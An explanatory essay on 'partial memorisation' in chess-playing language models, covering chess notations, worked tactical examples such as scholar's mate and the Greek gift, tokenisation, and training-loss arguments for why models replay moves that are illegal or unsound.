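# Partial memorisation of chess tactics in language models: why they replay moves that are illegal or unsound

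## Chess moves as text, and the error to be explained

A language model can play chess without a board by reading the moves played so far as text and predicting the text that comes next, which is ideally a move. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to the chess site Lichess in this way. The model played at roughly the level of a skilled human, though nobody had programmed the rules into it.

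Models that play from text also sometimes write a well-known attacking move, such as a queen capture on f7, when it is illegal or just loses the queen. One explanation is partial memorisation, in which the model has stored the move and the signal that usually comes before it, but not all the circumstances that make the move work. No published experiment appears to have isolated this mechanism, so the evidence for it is indirect.

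### Four notations

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column, or file (a to h, from White's left), and a number for its row, or rank (1 to 8, from White's side). In one simple position, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2; Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White moves the rook to e8, where it attacks Black's king along the back rank. This is checkmate because the king's own pawns block its escape.

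In standard algebraic notation (SAN) that move is `Re8#`. *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (Edwards, 1994) sets out the rules of SAN for chess software: a letter for the piece (none for a pawn), an "x" for a capture, the destination square, and then "+" for check or "#" for checkmate. SAN usually omits the starting square. It adds a file letter or a rank number only when two pieces of the same type could legally move to the same square, as in `Rae8`, where the rook on the a-file moves.

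The correct way to write one move in SAN can depend on whether a different move is legal. Edwards gives the case of two white knights, on c3 and g1, that both attack the empty square e2. Normally a writer would have to choose between `Nce2` and `Nge2` to show which knight moved. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to White's king, that knight may not move, and the other knight's move is written `Ne2`. The "+" and "#" signs likewise depend on the whole position after the move. A writer therefore needs to know the position to write SAN correctly every time, even though the notation leaves out much of it.

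UCI notation takes its name from the Universal Chess Interface, which lets a chess program exchange moves with the software that displays the board. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* gives examples such as `e2e4`, and `e7e8q` for a pawn that becomes a queen. The rook move above is `e1e8` in UCI. The notation always includes the starting square but doesn't name the moving piece, so `e1e8` would look the same if a queen made the move. A model that writes UCI therefore has to get the starting square right, which a model that writes SAN can leave open.

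Portable Game Notation (PGN) stores a whole game as header lines (players, date, result) followed by the moves in SAN. Edwards' sample, a 1992 game between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, begins `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6`. The list of moves doesn't include the position of the pieces at, say, move 20. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reader has to replay the moves to find it.

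Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) does the opposite. It describes one position and leaves out how the players got there. The rook position, before White's move, could be:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 30`

The first field describes the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The other five fields give the side to move, the castling rights, a possible en passant square, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

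### Legal moves and good moves

The castling and en passant fields are needed because the arrangement of the pieces does not fully determine which moves are legal. Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2023), a player may not castle with a king that has already moved, even if it has returned to its square, and may capture en passant only on the move right after the enemy pawn's double step. The more ordinary rules depend only on where the pieces currently stand. A rook, bishop or queen may not pass over another piece, and no piece may land on a square occupied by a piece of its own colour. A king under attack is in check, and a player may not make a move that leaves or puts their own king in check. This last rule is awkward to apply from text because it can forbid a move by a piece far from the king. A player whose king is in check and who has no legal move is checkmated.

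A legal move can still be terrible. Good moves often rely on a tactic, which *Chess Tactics*, a glossary on Chess.com, defines as a move or series of moves that brings a player an advantage. A tactical motif is a short forcing pattern that recurs in many games with different pieces around it. Lichess's *Puzzle Themes* lists dozens of motifs with the number of puzzles for each: 836,007 for the fork (one piece attacks two at once), 385,905 for the pin (a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it), 209,848 for the back-rank mate and 46,391 for attacks on f2 or f7. These counts show how often the same few ideas recur in puzzles, but not how common each motif is in ordinary games.

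In the small position above, `Re8#` is a back-rank mate. With a white pawn on e4, the rook cannot reach e8, so the move is illegal. With a black rook on d8 instead, the move is legal but unsound, because Black can take the rook and avoid mate.

Researchers usually measure unsound moves with a chess engine, most often Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and replies for the line that is best against the best defence. The number of positions to search grows quickly with depth, and a full search must go nine half-moves deep to find a mate in five moves. The engine then scores the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Centipawn loss is the amount by which a move worsens that score compared with the engine's best move. With the black rook on d8 the position is about level, and after `Re8+` and the capture White is a rook down. Players traditionally count a rook as five pawns,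 so the loss is at least 500 centipawns.

Stockfish no longer ties its scale to material; a score of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A loss of 300 centipawns can turn a level game into a lost one or only slightly reduce a crushing advantage. An illegal move has no centipawn loss, because it leads to no position that an engine could score. Centipawn loss also measures only how bad a move was and doesn't explain why the model chose it.

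### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a few characters of a chess move. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually appears at place t in the training text. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to what the text really contains. Winning does not enter into it.

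Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the start of a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, and the model brought out its own king in reply. This is one of the worst moves available, but it is a reasonable prediction if, as Carlini plausibly guesses, people who meet this opening are usually joking too and often answer in kind. In another game his colleague castled kingside, so the text ended in `O-O`, and the model extended the string with `-O`. That turned the colleague's move into queenside castling, which SAN writes `O-O-O`.

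### Three kinds of model

Researchers have studied chess errors in systems that take quite different inputs, so applying a result from one system to another requires justification.

Move-sequence models learn only from lists of moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from ten million games, gives the model moves in UCI notation but never the position. To do well, the model has to work out the position from the moves, including the castling rights and move counters. If it writes an illegal move, it may have chosen the move badly or made an earlier mistake in tracking the position.

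The simplest move-sequence models are n-gram models, which count how often each token followed the few before it. These models don't represent the board or the rules. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models with at most four tokens of history and notes that they could return illegal moves. Such a model can store a cue and the move that tends to follow it, but it cannot account for a rook that has stood on d8 for fifteen moves, because the move that put it there is outside the model's window. A program can therefore produce chess moves by replaying patterns. The open question is how much neural networks, which can use the whole game, still do this.

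Position-to-move models receive the complete position and return a move, or a probability for each move. The policy networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero work this way when researchers run them without the engines' usual search. Because such a network doesn't have to work out the position from earlier moves, a bad move suggests that it misjudged the position. Illegal moves are less informative here, since the designers can restrict the output to legal ones.

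General language models, such as GPT-4.1, are trained on text of every sort, and researchers prompt them with a game or a position. The contents of the prompt greatly affect how often the models play legal moves, so an illegal-move rate means little unless the prompt is known. *ChessArena* (2025) had GPT-4.1 play fast games. With neither a list of legal moves nor the history of the game, 68.4% of its moves were legal. Adding the history in PGN raised this to 75.4%, while giving it the list without the history raised it to 98.2%. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets models request both the board and the legal moves, because the models of the time could not play consistently without the list. Yet Carlini gave an older model plain PGN and saw no invalid moves among at least a few thousand.

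A general model may not use a description of the board well even when the description is correct. Hu and colleagues gave six such models positions without pawns, along with the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the value of such a position, apart from small effects of castling rights, which the researchers limited with an engine check. At most 10.6% of the 500 pairs got scores within 300 centipawns of each other. Both versions included every piece, yet the evaluations depended heavily on how the position was written. This would be expected if the models rely on familiar arrangements of pieces and squares, though the test concerned evaluations, not moves.

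### What partial memorisation claims

A tactical motif has a cue, a move and conditions for the move to work. In the back-rank mate, the cue is a king behind its own unmoved pawns with an enemy rook on an open file. The move takes the rook to the last rank. The conditions are that the rook's path is clear, its own king is safe, no defender can capture the rook or block the check, and the attacked king cannot escape. The claim is that a model may learn the cue and the move better than the conditions. A replayed pattern is a move the model produces because the cue is present, even though some of the conditions are not met.

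In terms of probabilities, consider only positions where the conditions fail. A model that had learned the whole motif would give the move almost no probability in any of them. Under partial memorisation,

p(move | cue present, conditions fail) > p(move | cue absent, conditions fail),

and the gap is big enough that the model sometimes plays the move. This is a matter of degree. A model might have learned that the path must be clear and still miss a defender on the other side of the board. The comparison also shows why a single blunder proves nothing, however familiar it looks: the claim is about what the cue does to the probability of the move.

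A model that recites a stored game verbatim continues a particular sequence of moves, and it has nothing to recite once the game leaves that sequence. Carlini played a few dozen games against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct that reached positions which, he writes, had never occurred online. The model still played well, which recitation cannot explain. Unlike a memorised sequence, a motif can be used in many different games, and a model can repeat the same mistake in applying it.

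Full knowledge of the rules would stop a model from replaying illegal moves but not unsound ones, because the rules allow a player to give a rook away. *ChessQA* (2025) puts its 1,100 questions on basic rules and board-reading in one category and motif recognition in another. A model could do well in the first category and still play `Re8+` onto a defended square.

An illegal or unsound move has at least three possible explanations besides partial memorisation. The model may have lost track of the board and played a move that suits a different position; when *ChessArena* had models play blindfold, DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed the board correctly in 5% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking in 1%. The model may track the position correctly but lack lookahead, and so miss the reply that refutes its move. This is perhaps what happened when Carlini's model sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked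 threatening but did not work. Or the model may be imitating weak players, whose blunders are among the moves it was trained to predict.

Carlini tested the model on puzzle positions reached in two ways, by the moves of the real game and by a bizarre but legal sequence that led to the same board. The model did only about half as well with the bizarre sequences. He suggests that it may have inferred that the players were weak, or that the strange moves may have corrupted its representation of the board. Partial memorisation would also fit the result, if the model recalls a tactic partly from the moves that usually lead up to it, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

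## How one written move can be mate, illegal or a blunder

The best-known quick attack on f7 is scholar's mate, a trap common among beginners. At the start of a game, only the king defends Black's pawn on f7. White attacks the pawn with the queen and a bishop and, if Black doesn't defend, takes it with the queen, giving mate on move four. Black can easily defend in several ways, after which the same capture still looks natural but no longer works.

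### The capture on f7

Suppose a game begins `1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5`. The white bishop on c4 and queen on h5 both attack f7. If Black replies `3... Nf6` (the dots mark a move by Black), White plays `4. Qxf7#`. Black's king cannot take the queen because the bishop guards it, and no other black piece can reach f7. The queen also attacks e7, and Black's own pieces fill the other squares around the king. The documentation of python-chess, a software library that checks moves against the rules, uses this mate as its first example. The moves there come in a slightly different order but reach the same final position, which the library reports as checkmate.

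Black does better with `3... g6`, which blocks the queen's diagonal and attacks the queen. White retreats with `4. Qf3` and threatens the same mate, this time along the f-file. Black then plays `4... Nf6`. The knight now stands between the queen and the pawn, so `5. Qxf7` is illegal.

Black can also defend with `3... Qe7`. The capture is legal again and gives check, but the black queen now guards f7 along with the king. After `4. Qxf7+ Qxf7 5. Bxf7+ Kxf7`, White has lost a bishop for a pawn, a net loss of about two pawns if a bishop is worth three.

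| Black's defence | What decides the result | `Qxf7` is | In UCI | Position before the capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `3... Nf6` | The path is clear and only the king guards f7 | mate | `h5f7` | `r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4` |
| `3... g6 4. Qf3 Nf6` | A knight on f6 blocks the queen | illegal | `f3f7` | `r1bqkb1r/pppp1p1p/2n2np1/4p3/2B1P3/5Q2/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 2 5` |
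| `3... Qe7` | The black queen also guards f7 | a blunder | `h5f7` | `r1b1kbnr/ppppqppp/2n5/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4` |

The mate also requires White's bishop to protect the queen on f7. After `1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6`, no other white piece protects that square and the bishop is still on f1, so `3. Qxf7+ Kxf7` loses the queen for a pawn.

### What SAN and UCI leave out

In SAN, the string `Qxf7#` gives a piece, a capture, a destination and a mate sign. In the position with the knight on f6, everything before the `#` matches the board, since White has a queen and there is a black pawn on f7 to take. But the string omits the queen's starting square and path, the pieces that guard f7 and any pin on the queen, which include nearly all the conditions of the motif.

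The suffix carries some information about the position. After `3... Qe7` the correct string is `Qxf7+`, so a model that writes `Qxf7#` has made an error that a reader can see without an engine. Software may discard this clue, though. Edwards' standard, as reproduced in *PGN Reference*, never uses the check and mate signs to identify a move, and it suggests that programs insert missing ones when they read a game. In its opening example, python-chess accepts plain `Qxf7` and detects the mate. A researcher who stores only the parsed move cannot tell whether the model wrote a mate sign.

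A missing or needless extra letter, as in `Rae8`, can also be a sign that the model has misread a pin.

UCI makes a different set of mistakes visible. With the white queen on f3 and the black knight on f6, a model might write `h5f7`, which starts from a square the queen has already left, or `f3f7`, which starts from the right square but passes through the knight. In SAN, both errors are the same string. But `h5f7` is also the correct UCI for both the mate after `3... Nf6` and the blunder after `3... Qe7`, with no suffix to distinguish them. *ChessQA* adopted UCI because the string identifies a move without reference to the board. That makes answers easy to mark, but it doesn't show whether the move is good.

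Because a UCI move begins with the starting square, a researcher can supply that square and see which destination the model adds. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested models this way in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. In one example, they prompt a model with `f1`, where White has a bishop. Answering `g1` would suggest that the model does not treat the piece as a bishop, and answering `g2` would suggest that it has missed the white pawn there.

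Toshniwal and colleagues trained a small language model on 200,000 games and tested it on other games, after sequences of 51 to 100 moves that did not occur in the training data. When given the starting square of the piece that the human player moved next, the model chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time. For other movable pieces the figure was 91.9%, so illegal answers were more than three times as common. A model trained on only 15,000 games did much worse on both, at 74.0% and 65.5%, so more data removed a larger share of the errors for the pieces people chose to move. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the other pieces had legal moves but no meaningful ones, and that a model trained on real games mostly sees meaningful moves. This would fit partial memorisation, but it would equally fit a model that has learned the rules fairly well and has had less practice applying them to pieces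 that players have little reason to move.

### A bishop on h7 and a rook on e8

In the "Greek gift", another old motif, White gives up a bishop on h7 to draw out a castled king. It works in this position, where Black has just castled on move six:

`rnbq1rk1/pppn1ppp/4p3/3pP3/1b1P4/2NB1N2/PPP2PPP/R1BQK2R w KQ - 5 7`

White plays `7. Bxh7+ Kxh7 8. Ng5+`, and Black must give up the queen to avoid mate. If the king goes back to g8, for instance, `9. Qh5` threatens `Qh7#`, and Black can prevent it only by giving the queen for the knight on g5.

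Now let White castle instead, and let the game go on `7. O-O Re8 8. Re1 Nf8`:

`rnbqrnk1/ppp2ppp/4p3/3pP3/1b1P4/2NB1N2/PPP2PPP/R1BQR1K1 w - - 9 9`

The bishop still attacks h7, Black's king is still on g8 and White's knight can still jump to g5. But Black's knight on f8 now guards h7. After `9. Bxh7+ Nxh7`, White has a pawn for the bishop and Black's king hasn't moved. `10. Ng5` is no longer check, and Black can take the knight. The move is written `Bxh7+` in SAN and `d3h7` in UCI in both positions, and the `+` is correct in both, so neither notation shows that the move is a mistake here.

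The back-rank mate can fail because of a piece at the other end of the board. Add a black rook on a1 to the position described earlier, where `Re8` was mate:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/r3R1K1 w - - 0 30`

The e-file is still open and the black king is still shut in, but `Re8` is illegal because only the rook on e1 shields White's king on g1 from Black's rook on a1. If a model wrote `e1e8` here, the piece and starting square would be right and the path would be clear. Only the pin would make the move illegal.

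A failed motif does not always worsen the player's position. If Black has no rook and the h-pawn is on h6 instead of h7, White plays `Re8+`, the king steps to h7, and White has lost nothing. A model that wrote `Re8#` would still have marked the move as mate incorrectly, so wrong suffixes and centipawn loss measure different errors. Pairs of positions that keep the cue but change one condition are also well suited to testing whether a model is replaying a pattern.

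### From a move to tokens

A model writes a move in one or more steps, depending on how its designers split text into tokens. Chess-GPT, a model trained on raw PGN, works one character at a time. SAN moves have between two and seven characters, and `Qxf7#` takes five predictions:

p(Qxf7#) = p(Q) · p(x | Q) · p(f | Qx) · p(7 | Qxf) · p(# | Qxf7),

where every term also depends on the game so far. The piece comes first, the destination later and the mate sign last. Nothing in the format requires the model to establish that a capture is mate before it writes the capture.

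When White's queen is on f3 and Black's knight is on f6, a model that has written `Qx` can finish legally only with `Qxf6`, which loses a queen for a knight because Black's queen recaptures. The illegal `Qxf7` differs only in the last digit. If the familiar capture has already led the model to write `Qx`, knowing the rules perfectly when it writes that digit can only replace an illegal move with an unsound one.

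Writing a move in steps need not cause errors. A perfect predictor would give `Q` the total probability of all queen moves, so it would already have taken the knight into account. The way a program picks tokens can also cause problems. Suppose three queen moves have a probability of 15% each and one knight move has 40%. A program that always picks the most likely next character will write `Q`, because the queen moves total 45%, and will end up with a move less than half as likely as the knight move.

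The first letter may also not show which piece the model is moving. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that after `e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6` the letter `B` could stand for the bishop on f1 or the one on c1. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that the correct board is unclear part way through a move, such as at the "f" in `Nf3`. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) deals with this by reading the board only at the last token of each move.

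That work encodes each UCI move as two tokens, or three for a promotion such as `e7e8q`. Toshniwal and colleagues likewise give each square its own token. The model therefore predicts the starting square before the destination, so a wrong starting square can be detected immediately.

*Chess-World-Model* encodes each move as a single token. There are 64 × 64 × 5 = 20,480 possible combinations of start, destination and promotion, of which 1,968 occur in its games. Because a move is one token, the model can't begin a move that has no legal completion. But `h5f7` and `f3f7` are unrelated tokens at the start of training, so the model has to learn that what it knows about capturing on f7 from one square can carry over to the other. In SAN, the two captures share the string `Qxf7`, which might make the motif easier to learn but also easier to apply where it doesn't work.

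Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, splits the move differently. His model predicts the starting square, destination, piece and promotion separately, and a program adds the four log-probabilities for every legal move and plays the one with the highest total. He notes that the model cannot directly tie a destination to a particular starting square. In the blocked f7 position, this scoring could turn a memorised queen capture into a bishop blunder, though Badanin reports no such case. The queen cannot reach f7, but if the usual capture makes f7 a likely destination, that raises the score of `Bxf7+`, which is legal and loses the bishop to the king.

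The legality filter also hides mistakes that the model would still make without it. In a 30-minute training run, Badanin removed some impossible options from the model's choices, such as moves from squares where it had no piece. When he measured the resulting model without the filter, its loss was 6.43, compared with 3.34 for a model trained without the filter. The model trained with the filter had never learned to avoid those options itself.

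Designers can avoid most of these problems by giving the model the board, with one token per square, instead of the moves. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that this works much better than move tokens, and cites early evidence that models given moves use their capacity to reconstruct the board at each token. With square tokens, the input includes the knight on f6, though the model still has to account for the knight blocking the move.

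### Chess in a general model's tokens

General language models use a tokeniser built for ordinary text, which merges characters that often occur together. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, found that their model's tokeniser represented square names inconsistently. They also worried that words such as "bishop" and "knight" would carry meanings from outside chess, so they added new tokens for the 64 squares and the 12 types of piece. Similar merges can occur in position descriptions written in FEN. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) made a model read FEN character by character, because its tokeniser could otherwise merge a pawn and a neighbouring king into the single token `pk`.

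Cook's *Practical consequences of tokenization details* relays another writer's finding that open models played far worse when the prompt ended in `2. ` with a trailing space than when it ended in `2.` without one. This is probably because the space and the first letter of the move form one token in ordinary game text, so a space on its own is an unusual place to continue from. Both prompts describe the same position, so a bad move after the trailing space may have nothing to do with chess, let alone with a memorised tactic. Schmid, Maag and colleagues similarly found, in *Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess*, that a token marking the start of the game helped reduce errors, although it carries no information about the position.

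Notation also affects what a general model can learn. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained general models to choose moves and found that they made real progress with SAN but did much worse with UCI. The paper suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that the models' original training data probably contained far more chess in SAN. If so, most of the material on tactics in that data is in SAN, which leaves out the starting square.

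## How training on games can leave out a tactic's conditions

Suppose the cue for a tactic appears in 1,000 positions in a model's training games. The tactic works in 900, and the players use it in all 900. In the other 100, a blocked line, a pin or an extra defender spoils it, and they play something else. Whether the model learns these exceptions depends partly on how much ignoring them increases its loss.

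### What a missing condition costs

A model that sees only the cue can do no better than give the move a probability of 0.9 every time. Measured in nats (that is, with natural logarithms), its loss is 0.105 in each of the 900 positions (−ln 0.9). In each of the 100 exceptions it pays 2.303 nats (−ln 0.1), because it left only a tenth of its probability for all the other moves. A model that also knows the condition pays neither, so the average difference is

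0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325 nats

each time the cue occurs. (In the exceptions, both models still have to predict which other move the player chose, but that costs them the same.) *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) derives a gap of the same form between models with and without access to a hidden variable that decides whether a memorised answer is right.

If the cue arises once in 10,000 moves, the difference is about 0.00003 nats per move, far too small to notice in the overall loss. But the cue-only model plays the tactic in all 100 exceptions under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely move, and in about 90 if the program samples moves according to their probabilities.

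This calculation uses an invented case. It shows that the gap would add little to the loss, but a trained model might still close it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measured, on ordinary text, how much loss two general language models incur by giving probability to invalid next tokens. Ruling out those tokens lowered the loss by about 0.0003 nats per byte for the smaller model, out of a total of about 1.06, and by 0.0002 for the larger one. A whole class of impossible outputs therefore barely affects the average loss. Yet the larger model gave them less probability, which suggests that better models do reduce errors this small.

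Even when the average loss is small, the model may see many examples. If a game lasts 80 moves, counting both players, ten million games (the size of the *Chess-World-Model* benchmark) would contain 80,000 cues and 8,000 exceptions. The 15,000 games in the smaller training set of Toshniwal and colleagues would contain only 12 exceptions.

### What game records leave out

Even when the training data includes an exception, the game record doesn't show why the player avoided the tactic. In the f7 example, a sensible White plays another move if a knight blocks the queen, which makes the capture illegal, or if Black's queen guards the pawn, which makes it a blunder. In both cases, the record contains only the move White played instead. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* makes the general point that next-token training does not let a model distinguish illegal moves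 from strategically bad ones.

If each move is one token, a training update raises the score of the move played in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that move. It lowers the score of every other move in proportion to that move's own probability. *Stop Jostling* (2026) gives the example of a model learning that "Bobby" follows the title of a song, where the update also lowers the scores of irrelevant words such as "cat". In chess, the same formula lowers the scores of illegal captures, blunders and good alternatives.

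The two cases differ faintly in the data, because weak players sometimes capture on a defended f7, while nobody in a valid game record captures through a knight. With enough games, a model could learn that the first move is rare and the second never happens. But giving an illegal move a probability of 1% adds only about 0.01 nats to the model's loss at that position, so training only weakly pushes that probability towards zero.

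Toshniwal and colleagues found that their models' first choices were usually legal. But when the researchers took as many of the top-ranked predictions as there were legal options, only about 85% were legal. The models therefore ranked some illegal options above legal ones, which the researchers again attributed to training on meaningful moves.

One remedy is to change the training target. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained some models to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves, so that the target separated illegal moves from bad ones. This didn't clearly help. When models trained on 16 million Lichess games faced an opponent playing random legal moves, those with the new target eventually made an illegal move in 91% of games, compared with 11% for those with ordinary next-token training. However, many models with the new target became extremely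 unreliable once a game passed the 150-move limit of the training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much the selection of moves in game records matters.

The exceptions may also be harder to learn because their answers are less predictable. When a mating capture works, nearly every good player chooses it. When it fails, there may be ten reasonable moves, and each game shows only one. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed the last layer of a language model and derived that k equally likely continuations take k times as much capacity to store as one, and that early learning is k times slower. They confirmed their predictions on artificial tasks and found signs of the same effects in models trained on real text. In chess, this might make the exceptions slower to learn, though a model could learn to avoid the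 capture long before it learned what to play instead.

### Conditions set many moves earlier

When a model reads a game as a list of moves, a tactic's condition may depend on the last move, such as `4... Nf6`, or on a rook move fifteen moves earlier. Training can stall before the model learns to use the older move. Suppose the tactic has 900 successes and 100 exceptions, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 each time. Each success pushes the tactic's score up by 0.1 and each exception pushes it down by 0.9, so both totals are 90 and they cancel out. If nothing in the model responds to the older move yet, the average update is zero and doesn't move the model towards using it.

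Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved a general version of this. The gradient of the average loss vanishes when the model's predictions and their sensitivity to its parameters depend only on the recent part of the text, and the predictions are right on average given that part. They then trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial sequences in which each token depended on the three before it. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus matching the losses of simpler predictors that ignored some or all of the earlier tokens.

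The transformers eventually left these plateaus, so the result predicts a delay rather than a permanent gap. It is not known how long the delay would last for a chess motif.

Finding the old move may not be enough, either, because the rook could have moved again or Black could have lost it. The model has to keep the position up to date. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers often retrieve information from earlier text instead, and that they can be unreliable even at simple tracking of a changing state. In *Chess-World-Model*, recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one move to the next, strongly outperformed a transformer at reconstructing the board. Those models had only about 3 and 8 million parameters, so the gap may differ at larger sizes. Position-to-move models avoid the tracking problem because they receive the current position as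 input.

### Common exceptions before rare ones

A motif can fail for several reasons, and they won't be equally common. Suppose that blocked lines cause 90 of the 100 exceptions and pins cause the other 10. The same calculation gives the extra loss for each state of knowledge:

| What the model knows besides the cue | Extra loss over the 1,000 positions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 325 nats |
| Pins only | 302 nats |
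| Blocked lines only | 55 nats |
| Both | 0 nats |

Learning about blocked lines first saves 270 nats, compared with 23 for learning about pins first. If training favours the larger saving, the model should learn about blocked lines first and may keep moving pinned pieces for much longer.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn skills in separate chunks, starting with those they need most often. They confirmed the model's predictions on toy datasets but found only tentative support in language models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model also assumes the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In the example, pins would then take nine times as long to learn as blocked lines. More passes through the same games might not make up for the shortage of pins. *Data-Constrained Language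 Model Pretraining* (2026) argues from the same theory that repeating the data doesn't create new rare skills.

The order in which a model learns skills may depend on how they build on each other, as well as on their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival accounts in which some skills are prerequisites for others, and evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Recognising a pin requires seeing that a line would open if a piece moved, so a model might have to learn about blocked lines first, however common pins were.

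*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) provides the closest evidence from chess. It describes a 270-million-parameter model trained to choose a move from a given position. In the one puzzle followed through training, the model first learned to move only its own pieces, a condition that applies in every position. At the end of training, its only illegal moves on 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles were four attempts to move a pinned piece. This is the order one would expect if models learn common conditions first, but pins are also harder to detect, and the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

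### Experiments with planted cues

Outside chess, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether networks rely on a cue that usually works. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, they trained a simple classifier on artificial data where a cue agreed with the right answer 90% of the time, as in the chess example. A second feature was fully reliable, but the classifier learned it more slowly. In one version, where nothing else distinguished the training examples, the classifier learned the cue first and then turned to the reliable feature, because only that feature gave the right answer in the exceptions.

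In the other version, each example also had its own random features. The classifier used them to memorise the individual exceptions, and its training loss fell to zero. This left no training signal for learning the reliable feature, so the classifier failed on new exceptions.

A chess model could do the same, since the sequence of moves before a middlegame position is often unique to one game. The model could memorise that White didn't capture on f7 in that game without learning why. But memorising single examples usually takes repetition, and chess models may be trained on each game only a few times (three, for the models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*). *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) adds some evidence that networks store exceptions separately. Interfering with certain neurons substantially lowered accuracy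 on the exceptions and had little effect on the majority of cases.

Language models pick up such cues too. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered a set of multiple-choice questions so that C was the right answer 75% of the time. After training on these questions with a method that replaces written reasoning with internal vectors, a model chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, up from roughly 30%. Its overall accuracy was only slightly lower than after training on balanced questions, so the average score showed little of the change.

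In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a planted signal matched the right answer throughout training. When the researchers removed this correlation, models that wrote out their reasoning often followed the signal, while models that had no access to the signal were much more stable. This was a harsher test than the chess example because the training data contained no exceptions that could have corrected the models. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss on each token falls in the same way whether a model reasons or matches a superficial pattern.

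None of these experiments used chess. They make it plausible that a model would learn a tactic's cue before its conditions, but they don't establish that chess models fail to learn the conditions later.

### The case for one general rule

The loss calculation above counted a single motif, so it probably greatly understates the benefit of learning the rule about blocked lines. That rule applies to every move by a queen, rook or bishop, not only to captures on f7. If 1,000 motifs were as common as the one in the example and failed for the same reason, learning that reason once would save about 0.03 nats per move instead of 0.00003. A model that stored separate patterns would have to store the exceptions to each. Training may therefore favour the rule even though each tactic alone contributes little to the saving.

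Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a way to make this precise. They trained transformers on three kinds of artificial task and compared a solution that memorised the training tasks with one that worked for new tasks as well. A formula with three fitted constants (α, β and γ) predicted the balance between them:

preference for memorising = γN^(1−α) × (its advantage in loss) − (its extra complexity, scaled by β),

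where N is the length of training. More varied tasks made memorising more complex and favoured the general solution. Longer training and wider networks favoured memorising, because the memorising solution fitted the training data better. That advantage should be missing in chess, where a correct rule about blocked lines fits the games just as well as a list of exceptions. So if the comparison carries over, a chess model might start with the cue alone, which is simplest, but would have little reason to give up the rule once it had learned it.

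Experiments with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's, support this argument. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on lists of Othello moves after removing every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. The model's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time on test games, which stored sequences cannot explain. A model trained on championship games made illegal choices 5.17% of the time, but it also had far fewer games to learn from, so strong players' selection of moves may not be the cause.

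Mészáros and colleagues ran a similar test in chess. They trained a model on positions paired with Stockfish's best move, with no moves marked as illegal. They removed positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. Without any filter on its output, the model chose a legal move in all the familiar test positions and in 99.6% of puzzles of the kind they had removed. On artificial boards with as many as 15 white knights, the figure was 90.2%. Training only on good moves didn't prevent the model from learning most of the rules, at least when it was given the whole board.

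The model played illegal moves on four of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece on the board, so it nearly always coped with pins. In one of the four, it moved Black's queen to g2, which would have been mate, but the queen was pinned to its own king. This looks like a replayed pattern, though it is only one position.

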